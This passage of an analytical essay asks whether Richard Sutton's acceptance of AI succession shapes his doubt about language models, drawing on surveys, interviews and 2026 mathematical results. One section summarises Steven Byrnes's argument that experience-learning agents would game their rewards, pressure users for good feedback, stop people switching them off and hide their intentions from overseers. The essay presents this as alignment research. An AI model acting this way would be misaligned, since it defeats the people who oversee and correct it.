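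Over those years the mainstream changed almost completely. In 2001 he was criticizing systems that worked because their designers had clever insights into particular problems, and in 2025 he was criticizing systems that had been trained on much of the internet. He objected to both because they depended too much on people, so he may have been applying one principle consistently. But if an expert says in every decade that the field is going in the wrong direction, his saying so again is weaker evidence about the field today.

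He told Patel that he is happy to be out of step with his field for decades, because he has occasionally turned out to be right. He calls himself a "classicist" rather than a contrarian, since he believes his ideas match what people in many fields have long thought about the mind. Past vindication is some evidence of good judgment, but it can also make a person stop worrying about disagreement, and he may then overlook good objections.

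He may hold both views because he likes to dissent, without either view influencing the other. Many people recoil from succession, and most of the AI industry is betting on language models, so a dissenter could oppose the majority on both. But this explains only some of what he believes. He repeated the industry's median date for AGI without objecting to it. He also looks forward to agreeing with the majority, which someone who dissented for its own sake would not. He predicted in Shanghai that in eight years the industry would accept learning from experience at least as widely as it accepts language models now.

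### Oak Lab and its competitors

On July 13, 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they had left Keen to found a company, Oak Lab. Constantin reported that Sutton praised Keen and Carmack, and described Oak Lab as taking "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". The lab's algorithms are supposed to learn from experience as it happens, without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The announcement called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", a criticism that applies to much more than language models.

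Oak Lab is a for-profit company. Sutton told reporters in Shanghai that its fundraising was going smoothly, though he had not yet closed any deals. He expects to patent some of its core technology for a while and use the income to pay for research. He also works with a nonprofit, the Openmind Research Institute, which shares its findings openly. He sees urgent market demand for the next breakthrough after language models, and investors do seem willing to fund alternatives. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports seed funding for Adaption Labs, another startup whose models are meant to learn while in use.

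Sutton therefore has a financial reason to describe language models as limited. If investors believed that these models would soon learn continually, a company selling continual learning would look like a worse investment. In June, a month before the launch, he argued that generative AI is good at imitation but incapable of real discovery because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* linked that argument to the company's purpose. On the Sequoia podcast, Sutton mentioned that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. But Javed said on the same podcast that their algorithms could train a new foundation model from scratch, so Oak Lab might also profit by improving language models.

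His doubt cannot have begun with the company, because he presented the design behind it, the OaK architecture, eleven months before he founded it. But he was then at Keen, which was also a business that bet on reinforcement learning. He told the Shanghai reporters that he had spent three years at his previous company, so he has had a commercial reason to favor his own approach since about 2023.

He worked for DeepMind from 2017 until he moved to Keen. DeepMind belongs to Google and so has a large stake in language models. Rifat's account of the 2023 Toronto session still describes him as a DeepMind scientist. He accepted succession at both kinds of employer, which suggests that his acceptance doesn't follow his financial interests. His doubt about language models is harder to test this way. His clearly dated criticisms come from after he left DeepMind, which fits a commercial explanation,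 but language models only came to dominate the field around the time he was leaving.

Laboratories that sell language models have the same kind of interest in the opposite conclusion, because they need customers and investors to believe that the models will keep improving. Far more money depends on that belief. Javed argued that an alternative to today's methods would have to get worse results before it got better ones, and that the big laboratories are "so locked into a product" that they can't accept that. He competes with them, so his description needs checking too. Still, an outsider who discounts Sutton's forecast because of Oak Lab should discount a laboratory executive's confidence in language models for the same reason.

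Opinions inside any such company are less informative because of how it hires. Javed said everyone Oak Lab hires "has to come to see what we see", and Sutton wants the team to be "super aligned". That may be a sensible way to run a small laboratory, but it means the staff will agree with each other whether or not the founders are right. The same is true of a language-model company whose researchers joined because they believed in its methods.

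### What the order of events can test

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates can rule out some explanations. Sutton's work on learning goes back to the early 1980s, and by November 2001 he had published the objection he later applied to language models. His earliest known remarks on succession date from about 2015. They appear in the talk that Jacobin quoted and in the slides, whose most recent data are from 2014.

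Many of his criticisms of AI that learns from human data can be dated to 2025 or later. In 2025 he gave a conference talk on the "era of experience", which Amii published. The talk drew on a paper he had written with David Silver, a leader of the AlphaGo project. That September he said AI was starting to reach the limits of human data, according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), and Oak Lab came later. He may well have criticized language models before 2025, but not much before they became prominent.

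This order rules out doubt about language models as the origin of his acceptance of succession, and Oak Lab as the origin of either view. A wish for succession probably didn't lead him to his theory of learning either, since he had been developing the theory for about thirty years before his first known discussion of succession. But he may have thought about succession long before he spoke about it. The slides reproduce a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes calling future machines our "mind children".

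By 2020, before language models arrived, Sutton already had his theory of learning, his habit of dissent and his picture of a worthy successor. Any of these could have contributed to his doubt, and we can't tell which did from the timing alone. To separate the effect of the theory from that of accepting succession, we would need people who hold the theory but don't accept succession. Javed is a partial example. He made most of the same criticisms of language models to Sequoia Capital and said nothing there about welcoming succession. This suggests that the theory can produce the doubt by itself, but he is also Sutton's former student and business partner, so loyalty or money could have contributed.

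| Explanation | Predicted judgment of language models | Fit with Sutton's record |
|---|---|---|
| He wants succession soon | Too favorable | Poor. He doubts them, and his median date has stayed at 2040 |
| He wants a certain kind of successor | Too unfavorable if they seem like mimics | Possible. The direction is right, but he made the same objection to databases in 2001 |
| He thinks mistakes are cheap | Careless, in whichever direction he already leaned | Weak. He sees some dangers, and a mistake would cost him personally |
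| He is calm because succession seems far off | Unfavorable, with the doubt coming before the acceptance | Poor. Acceptance came first, and he is trying to bring human-level AI closer |
| He is relieving discomfort about building AI (Kulveit) | Usually favorable | Possible for his acceptance, poor for his doubt |
| He has a long-standing research program | Unfavorable, because they stop learning | Good. He published the objection two decades before ChatGPT |
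| He has a habit of dissent | Unfavorable while they dominate the field | Fair. He has often said the field is lost, but he welcomes the prospect of agreement |
| He has a commercial stake | Unfavorable for a rival, favorable for a seller | Too late to have started the doubt, but it could strengthen it or make him voice it more |

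## How the two views combine among AI researchers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, is a better comparison with Sutton than Sutton's business partner Javed is. Like Sutton, Byrnes thinks human competence comes mainly from reinforcement learning and planning, and doubts that language models will become superintelligent. But he expects a later kind of AI to kill us.

### Byrnes on the "Era of Experience"

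In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes replied to Sutton and David Silver's paper on the era of experience. He agreed with much of the paper, including its forecast that agents learning mainly from experience would surpass humans. He objected to the part about alignment, which means getting such agents to do what people want.

An agent of this kind needs a reward function, the piece of code that scores what it does. Silver and Sutton suggest basing the score on measurements of the world. If a user wanted to get fit, the score might depend on their heart rate, sleep and step count. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the mix of measurements in response.

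Byrnes answers that an agent could earn a high score in ways nobody wants. It could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and stop anyone from switching the agent off. Asking the user for feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Adjusting the mix of signals helps only if some available mix is safe, and he thinks none is.

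Developers already deal with misbehaving agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents can plan well enough to foresee a shutdown and hide their intentions, and then to fail suddenly. If he is right, years of impressive and profitable results would be little evidence that more capable agents were safe.

Byrnes worries less about the character of language models. A model that has learned to predict human writing also produces it, so it picks up human habits along with human knowledge. He accepts that a chatbot that seems kind probably isn't secretly indifferent to whether its users live or die. An agent that learns from experience doesn't acquire habits this way. It may watch people wait in line and learn what happens to them, but that doesn't make it want to wait its turn. He thinks such an agent would treat people decently only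 when that served its own goals, unless somebody invents a reward function that makes it care about them, which nobody has done yet.

Sutton and Byrnes therefore hold similar theories of learning and agree that language models fall short, but Byrnes fears an agent that makes its own long-term plans, which is close to Sutton's idea of a worthy successor. Byrnes's case is better evidence than Javed's that the theory can lead someone who doesn't welcome succession to doubt language models.

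Byrnes also has a stake in doubting that language models will become superintelligent. He has spent years on the safety of a different kind of AI, while by his estimate more than 90% of safety researchers concentrate on language models. If language models did become superintelligent, much of his work would lose its purpose. But he can't take much comfort in his doubt, because he thinks the other kind of AI would be worse.

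#### His position in 2026

Byrnes has kept his view as language models have improved. In early 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he put the chance of "doom" at about 90%. He admitted that language models could now do more than he would probably have guessed beforehand, but he still thought they had shortcomings that would never go away.

In June he withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used in a 2023 essay about language models. He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better at chess but aren't going to take over the world, and said language models might likewise keep improving and still lack something essential. He guessed that the next kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away, but said it could come sooner or later. Sutton gave even odds for 2040, which is within this range.

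Shapira, who is also very worried about AI, had recently started using a coding agent and found it more capable and more obedient than he expected. This made him slightly less pessimistic. The agent's behavior didn't reassure Byrnes, who thinks that good behavior by language models is no evidence about the more powerful systems that will follow. That is consistent with his theory, but it means that his doubt about language models keeps good news about them from reducing his fear. If he expected superintelligence to develop from language models, he would have to count their good behavior as a reason for hope.

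### Judgments of capability and judgments of danger

Sutton and Byrnes agree about language models but disagree about how dangerous the models' successors will be, so any bias from accepting succession might affect only Sutton's judgment of danger. Byrnes supplies some evidence for this. He quotes a talk in which Sutton asked whether AIs were threatening us and said, "They don't even exist yet." But Sutton reasons confidently about what future AI will be able to do. This looks like a double standard that favors the conclusion someone who welcomed succession would want. It also fits the experiments in which people who liked a technology tended to think it was safe.

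However, Silver backed the same proposal about rewards, and a wish for succession probably doesn't explain why, since he has publicly supported making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Byrnes had earlier written a similar critique of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who also doubts language models and, according to Byrnes, also thought he already knew how to solve alignment. The three may simply be unfamiliar with the objections, which Byrnes says alignment researchers have understood for about fifteen years. Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk, though people who aren't concerned also have less reason to read about it.

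A person's judgment of the danger could also shape their attitude. Someone who expects AIs to cooperate with humans has a good reason to welcome them. Byrnes suspects that another factual belief shapes Sutton's attitude. He reads Sutton as seeing only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible and risking extinction, or having a permanent worldwide dictatorship prevent superintelligence. Someone who believed this could choose the first option and still think extinction would be bad. Byrnes thinks there are other options, such as working out how to make AIs care about us, and he concludes that Sutton is mistaken but doesn't want everyone dead.

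Their agreement about language models doesn't prove that Sutton's forecast is unbiased. Both men have built their careers on reinforcement learning, which could have led them to the same mistake. Byrnes's case shows that a person can doubt language models without accepting succession, but accepting it might still have strengthened Sutton's doubt.

### People who accept succession and expect it soon

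If Kulveit is right about why people come to accept AI succession, most people who accept it will have high expectations of language models. Reports from Silicon Valley partly support this. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before writing, heard people say that AI might start improving itself within months. Teslo also overheard some people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but thought this view was uncommon.

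Teslo found support for "handover", in which humanity survives but lets a benevolent AI direct its future, alarmingly common. Handover still gives control to AI, so people who favor it accept succession, at least on those terms. The most concrete plan for it is *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community. Torres (2026) describes it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* as a plan for people to willingly give all power to AIs they have found to be virtuous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, also led *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI agents built on language models take over more and more work. So some of the people who worry most about AI also accept a form of succession.

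Others attach fewer conditions. In 2025 David Price wrote a Wall Street Journal essay about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Price's examples besides Sutton included Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humanity. Another was Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly told guests at a 2015 birthday party that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of the industry, told Price that the people who hold such beliefs are few but very influential. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

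Elon Musk may now favor AI succession too. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) Many readers took this to mean that machines should replace us, though Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterward. His company xAI builds language models, but that isn't a forecast that they will reach general intelligence. Page's and Faggella's published remarks on succession don't include such a forecast either.

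The number of people who accept succession also depends on how it is defined. Sigal Samuel, writing for Vox, defined AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think even aligning AI with human values is wrong. That definition would exclude Kokotajlo. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term obscures a larger group who reject pure AI successors but want to turn themselves into digital beings that would replace our species.

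### Placing individuals

Few researchers have publicly taken a position on both questions. Those who have include at least one person in each cell:

| | Doubts language models | Expects much of them |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts succession | Richard Sutton | Daniel Kokotajlo (if people can trust the AIs) |
| Rejects succession | Steven Byrnes, Gary Marcus | Shengjia Zhao (tentatively) |

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one of the best-known critics of language models. He took Musk's bootloader remark to mean that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines", and called that terrifying. Zhao is one of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research, because AI might otherwise develop faster than people can understand or control it. Zhao added that the leading laboratories were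 very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Zhao's place is less certain than the others', because someone who wants control now might still accept a handover later.

Byrnes would be happy with AIs that did everything better than humans, provided they cared about our welfare. His attitude may therefore be closer to Kokotajlo's than it appears in the table, although the two disagree about language models.

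LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award, are harder to classify. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, repeats Wikipedia's figures for the chance each man gives of human extinction from AI, which are 50% for Hinton and 0% for LeCun. Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, so he probably rejects succession. But these numbers are forecasts, and a person could say 0% because they expect humans to stay in charge or because they expect AI to treat us well after taking over.

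A handful of prominent people can't show how common each combination is. Journalists look for striking opinions, which alone can create a false pattern. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers accept succession and 500 doubt language models, and that the views are independent, so 50 people hold both. If journalists interview everyone who holds at least one of these views, they will talk to 550 people. The 450 who don't accept succession will all doubt language models, because that is why journalists chose them, but only half of the 100 who accept succession will. A reader might conclude that accepting succession makes people more confident in language models. If journalists interviewed only the 50 people who hold both views, the reader would get the opposite impression.

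### What surveys have asked

Surveys of a broad sample can avoid this problem. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Half gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Gizmodo reported that about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. These answers are predictions, so they don't show who accepts succession.

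About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited to the survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined, partly because respondents had to assume for some questions that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. The forecast dates also depended heavily on the wording of the questions. The median date for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Asking instead about the full automation of labor moved the median by more than 69 years.

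For language models, the most relevant survey is from a 2025 AAAI panel. About three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. If acceptance of succession is as rare as Lanier and Teslo believe, it can't explain most of this doubt. Suppose 5 out of 100 researchers accept succession and all 5 doubt language models. Then 70 of the 75 doubters, or 93%, don't accept succession. Even if 20 researchers accepted it, at least 55 of the 75 doubters would not.

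Some of these doubters may expect more from today's methods than they did from those of early 2025, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning. Researchers can also doubt current methods and still expect AGI. In another survey, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. If the AAAI's respondents had answered the same way, at least a quarter of them would have shared Sutton's view that AGI is coming by some other route.

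Newer surveys come closer to connecting attitudes with forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. Among the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The same people answered both questions, but the institute's summary reports the results separately, so it doesn't show whether the hopeful experts expected AGI sooner.

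The panel's forecasts of AI capabilities may have been too low. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had already estimated this figure at 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This result makes it less likely that most researchers welcome succession by whatever AI comes next, although supporters of a careful handover might also want to slow down.

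### Disagreement that survives discussion

If wishes caused much of the disagreement about AI, we might expect long discussions to leave people about as far apart as before. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held such discussions between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. It calls the project an adversarial collaboration. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

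At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%. (The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization.) By the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring them closer to agreement, but they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

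The researchers mentioned motivated reasoning as one possible reason for this, but they didn't test it. Much of the disagreement seemed to come from general beliefs about how the world works. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. As in the earlier example of two researchers reading the same study, people with different starting beliefs can continue to disagree even when neither side is reasoning badly.

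The skeptics did not appear to welcome succession either. Many thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said the same policies were appropriate whether the chance was 1% or 25%. People who would all regard the outcome as terrible can therefore make very different forecasts.

The institute also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The researchers noted that not every participant would see this as bad, but the question didn't cover who would welcome it.

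### A survey that would ask both questions

No published survey seems to have asked the same researchers both whether they accept AI succession and whether they expect language models to reach general intelligence. A good survey would draw names at random from conference papers and laboratory staff lists, and follow up with people who didn't reply. It would ask how likely a system that began as a text predictor is to pass a specified test of general ability by a given year, and separately how likely any AI is to do so.

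The questions about succession would have to separate attitudes from predictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the answers to Field's question about when to build AGI, which range from "We should never build AGI" to building it as fast as possible. A similar scale could run from resisting succession in all circumstances to welcoming it even if humans died out, with accepting a peaceful handover in between. Respondents would answer once for successors built on language models and once for agents that learned from experience. They would also describe their theory of intelligence and their financial interests, so that researchers could compare people who differed only in their attitude to succession.

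Because acceptance is probably rare, the survey would have to be large. If 10% of researchers accept succession, and 75% of them doubt language models, compared with 60% of everyone else, the survey would need roughly 800 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At AI Impacts' response rate, that would mean inviting almost 6,000 people. Comparing only those with the same theory and the same kind of employer would require a larger sample.

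Even then, a correlation wouldn't show which view came first, so the researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute already does this. In its 2026 survey, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's overall impact that they had answered nine months earlier. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's later answers to questions about catastrophes caused by AI. If the institute added questions about succession and language models, it could see whether people lowered their forecasts for language models after coming to accept succession, or whether the forecasts changed first.

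## Whether the technical case against language models stands on its own

Sutton has published his reasons for doubting language models, so anyone can judge them without knowing what he hopes for. A biased person can have a sound argument, and a person with no stake in the matter can have a bad one. He has made his case to Patel, to Sequoia Capital and to audiences at MIT and in Shanghai, and it rests on five premises:

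1. The weights of a language model stop changing when training ends.
2. Predicting text gives a model no goal and no *ground truth*, meaning nothing that shows whether its output was right.
3. Human data are running out.
4. The world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance.
5. Systems built on human knowledge have always lost in the end to systems that learn or search for themselves.

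Whether predicting text counts as a goal is largely a question of definition, but most of the other claims in the technical case against language models are testable. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) restated Sutton's position as strongly as he could and then answered it. He mainly objected that Sutton draws sharp lines between things that overlap, such as imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

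### Learning after release

Sutton finds it absurd to claim PhD-level expertise for a system that no longer learns. He is right about how people use language models today, since companies mostly freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Patel answered that a model can still adapt within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. He suggested that developers could extend this by letting a model select what to retain and then train itself on it. But he was unsure how well that would work, and researchers had told him that the simplest version, training a model on everything it observes, works badly.

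Javed told Sequoia Capital that when a network trains on a single new example, the change also disturbs weights that store older knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, which makes programming software, avoids this by pooling data from many users and updating its autocomplete model in large batches. Javed accepted that this is continual learning, but said it is inefficient for someone who wants to teach their own copy of a model something specific.

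Sutton said on the same podcast that forgetting is "totally curable". He would give each weight its own step size, which controls how far a new example can move it, so that most weights hardly move. He would also keep adding units with random weights throughout the network's life and use training to find out which ones are useful. If this works, language model companies can adopt it, since Javed thinks it could be used to train a new foundation model. Javed even said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided learning continues afterward. That is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim to Patel that language models start in the wrong place.

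Sutton's proposed solution may also fail. According to The Tech, he told his MIT audience that the field has needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still doesn't have it. He gave this as the main reason he can't show large-scale examples of his own architecture. So the lack of reliable continual learning holds back Oak Lab at least as much as its competitors.

### Imitation as a starting point

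In the interview, Patel suggested that imitating people gives a system a good *prior*, or initial beliefs that experience can correct. Sutton disagreed. He said that a belief can be a starting point only if there is some truth for it to approximate, and that a conversation contains nothing from which a language model could learn the right thing to say.

Patel's reply describes imitation as reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, in which the model guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) and gets a reward that depends on how good the guess was. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of *p*. Ordinary text training moves the weights in the direction that raises *p*. If the model instead had to guess and was rewarded only for guessing right, the average adjustment would go in the same direction but be *p*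 times as large. For a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, learning by trial and error would therefore be 10,000 times slower than imitation, because the model would have to find the answer by guessing instead of getting it from the text.

The remaining difference, which Sutton had stressed, is that an agent's actions affect what happens to it next, while a model's guesses don't change the text. Patel agreed that what a person would probably write is not ground truth, but he thought it mattered more whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. The Olympiad models had combined pretraining with reinforcement learning, and he said nobody knew how to train such a system from scratch.

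Learning from human solutions first can make a large difference to reinforcement learning. Suppose, as an invented example, that a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, with ten options at each step. A system that chose at random would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from. A system that had learned from human solutions to pick the right step 90% of the time would solve the problem in about 12% of attempts, and reinforcement learning could improve it from there.

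Sutton has a stronger point about efficiency. When a model is rewarded only for a right final answer, each attempt gives it at most about one bit of information, even if the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. He told Patel that agents should learn from everything they sense, with reward as a small but crucial part. Patel agreed in his reply that AGI will need to learn this much from its surroundings, and that language models can't do it yet.

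The two also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands around and see what happens, and that no basic process of animal learning resembles imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt an Arctic seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. But as with language, a small addition can make most of the difference, so it is not obviously a mistake to build a machine that begins by copying people.

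### Human data and the size of the world

According to 金, Sutton said in his Shanghai speech of July 17, 2026, that the method of transferring knowledge from people to machines had reached its limit, because developers had used up many of the best sources. Agents that learn from experience avoid this problem because they produce more data as they do more. Patel had answered a similar argument by likening training data to fossil fuels, a comparison he borrowed from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Patel said that fossil fuels will run out too, but that nobody could have got from water wheels to solar panels without them.

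Developers also train models on synthetic data, which computers generate. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "just a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first have to hire experts on echolocation. When an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built and corrected those simulations. Javed's examples show that synthetic data can be expensive, but not that they can't work.

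In mathematics, a program can replace the expert by checking proofs written in Lean, a language designed for this purpose. It can accept or reject any number of proofs, so a model can keep learning from the results after it has read every published proof.

Sutton's premise about the size of the world is probably his most convincing. He told his hosts at Sequoia Capital that he cared what they were thinking, because they had discussed investing that day, and that he could not learn this from any synthetic data.

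Some learning therefore has to happen on the job. The premise supports continual learning, but it does not count against pretraining. A doctor who moves to a new hospital has to learn its routines and staff, but medical school is still useful. Sutton himself expects that developers will one day copy a trained robot and let each copy keep learning, so his agents would also start with much knowledge that they had not gathered themselves.

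### Whether human knowledge always loses

In one clear example from Sutton's history of AI, researchers programmed vision systems to detect edges, but systems that learned their own way of processing images did better. Sutton told Patel that people who start with human knowledge get locked into that approach, though he said he was speculating about why.

His favorite case also shows the limits of the argument. AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, beat the best human players. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and was even better, though Patel notes that it also used much more computing power. Patel expects that a system that learns everything for itself will eventually be best at general intelligence too. But AlphaGo was superhuman before anything overtook it. Language models could likewise reach general intelligence first and be overtaken later. Patel thinks this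 will happen, and that language models will build the successors that overtake them, based on Sutton's ideas.

The history therefore better supports a forecast that something will overtake language models than one that they will fall short of general intelligence. When Patel asked whether the pattern would still hold once AGI existed, Sutton called it an observation about the past 70 years that need not apply to the next 70. At MIT he said that language models were both an example of it and a counterexample, because they use massive computation but rely on human knowledge. He said "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach replaces them.

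### Discovery in 2026

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports Sutton's June 2026 argument that generative AI can't make real discoveries. In his account, discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention. A scientist, or evolution, produces many possibilities, tests them and keeps the ones that work. A purely generative model produces variety but can't tell which of its new ideas are good, so it loses them. Sutton quoted an old joke about a piece of work whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good.

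A month earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI solved ten more major problems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. That problem asks how large a network must be to guarantee a triangle with three sides of the same color, when every line has one of *k* colors.

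In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P = NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains an entirely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026).

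These are discoveries in the ordinary sense, and the construction in the October proof was novel and good. But they don't contradict the June argument as Sutton stated it. He limited it to "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their own output as they run. He also listed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent built on a language model, among the systems he considers capable of true discovery. The agent can select its better ideas by checking whether its programs pass their tests. Developers now train their leading models by reinforcement learning and often connect them to tools and checkers. The June argument therefore applies more to one component of these systems than to the systems as a whole.

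AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fits poorly on Sutton's list. DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning, on structures that experimenters had already determined. It estimates how accurate each prediction is, but it doesn't test the prediction against a real protein. If AlphaFold makes true discoveries, then learning from examples can achieve more than Sutton's argument suggests, at least when the examples come from nature instead of from human opinion.

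He seemed to go further in a July speech, five weeks or less after the June argument. According to the Chinese report of the speech, he said that all of today's AI models mainly pass on human knowledge and can't discover knowledge independently. This is hard to reconcile with the May disproof, or with his own praise of Claude Code, unless "independently" means without any human involvement. According to VentureBeat, human researchers do still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The Chinese report may also have shortened a more careful statement, since it says he cited AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, as evidence that learning from experience works.

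### Why mathematics might be a special case

Sutton can also answer, much as he did when Patel brought up the Olympiad, that proofs don't test his main claim. He told Sequoia Capital that in mathematics, as in Go, people already know the rules, and Lean specifies exactly how each step changes the state of a proof. Elsewhere, an agent has to learn what its actions will do before it can use that knowledge to plan. He said there were no instances of this in the field, but immediately added that there was probably a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero may be one, since it learned its own model of Atari games and planned with it. Javed narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the system has discovered itself.

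The distinction is real, but known rules don't make mathematics easy. If each step of a proof offered 100 plausible moves, there would be a trillion ways to choose the first six. A system that proves a famous conjecture must have learned which directions are promising, and it can't get that from the rules or the checker before it starts trying. So the proofs of 2026 refute the idea that systems built on language models can only rearrange what people have written. They don't show how well such systems can learn about a world whose rules they haven't been given. For example, VentureBeat's list for the same ten days in November includes a candidate framework for quantum gravity, and Lean can't determine whether nature follows it.

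More specific doubts about AI in mathematics have quickly become outdated. In July, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, partly because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. The next month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. It mentioned Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis among results that showed both AI's abilities and its limits. The proof came three months later, and a computer had verified it, which rules out the kind of gap-filling Buzzard described.

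#### Evidence on Sutton's side

Results on work that can't be checked automatically support Sutton better. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

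Those failings closely match Sutton's three steps. A model that reuses ideas produces too little variation, one that prefers its own weaker work evaluates badly, and one that stops at its first attempt has nothing to select from. Sutton would also predict the contrast with mathematics, because a proof checker supplies the evaluation that the models lack. But the tasks came from a single organization, and poor judgment in one generation of models may not last. Predicting that it will last would be like having treated Buzzard's doubt in July as permanent.

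Gowers has suggested a reason why judgment might be slow to improve. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that mathematicians publish tidy proofs and leave out their dead ends, so training data contain almost no record of which ideas people abandoned or why. This supports Sutton's view that human data leave out something essential. Models can produce their own dead ends during reinforcement learning, but Gowers adds that a system fast enough to try everything gains little by learning which attempts to skip.

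### How far Sutton has revised his claim

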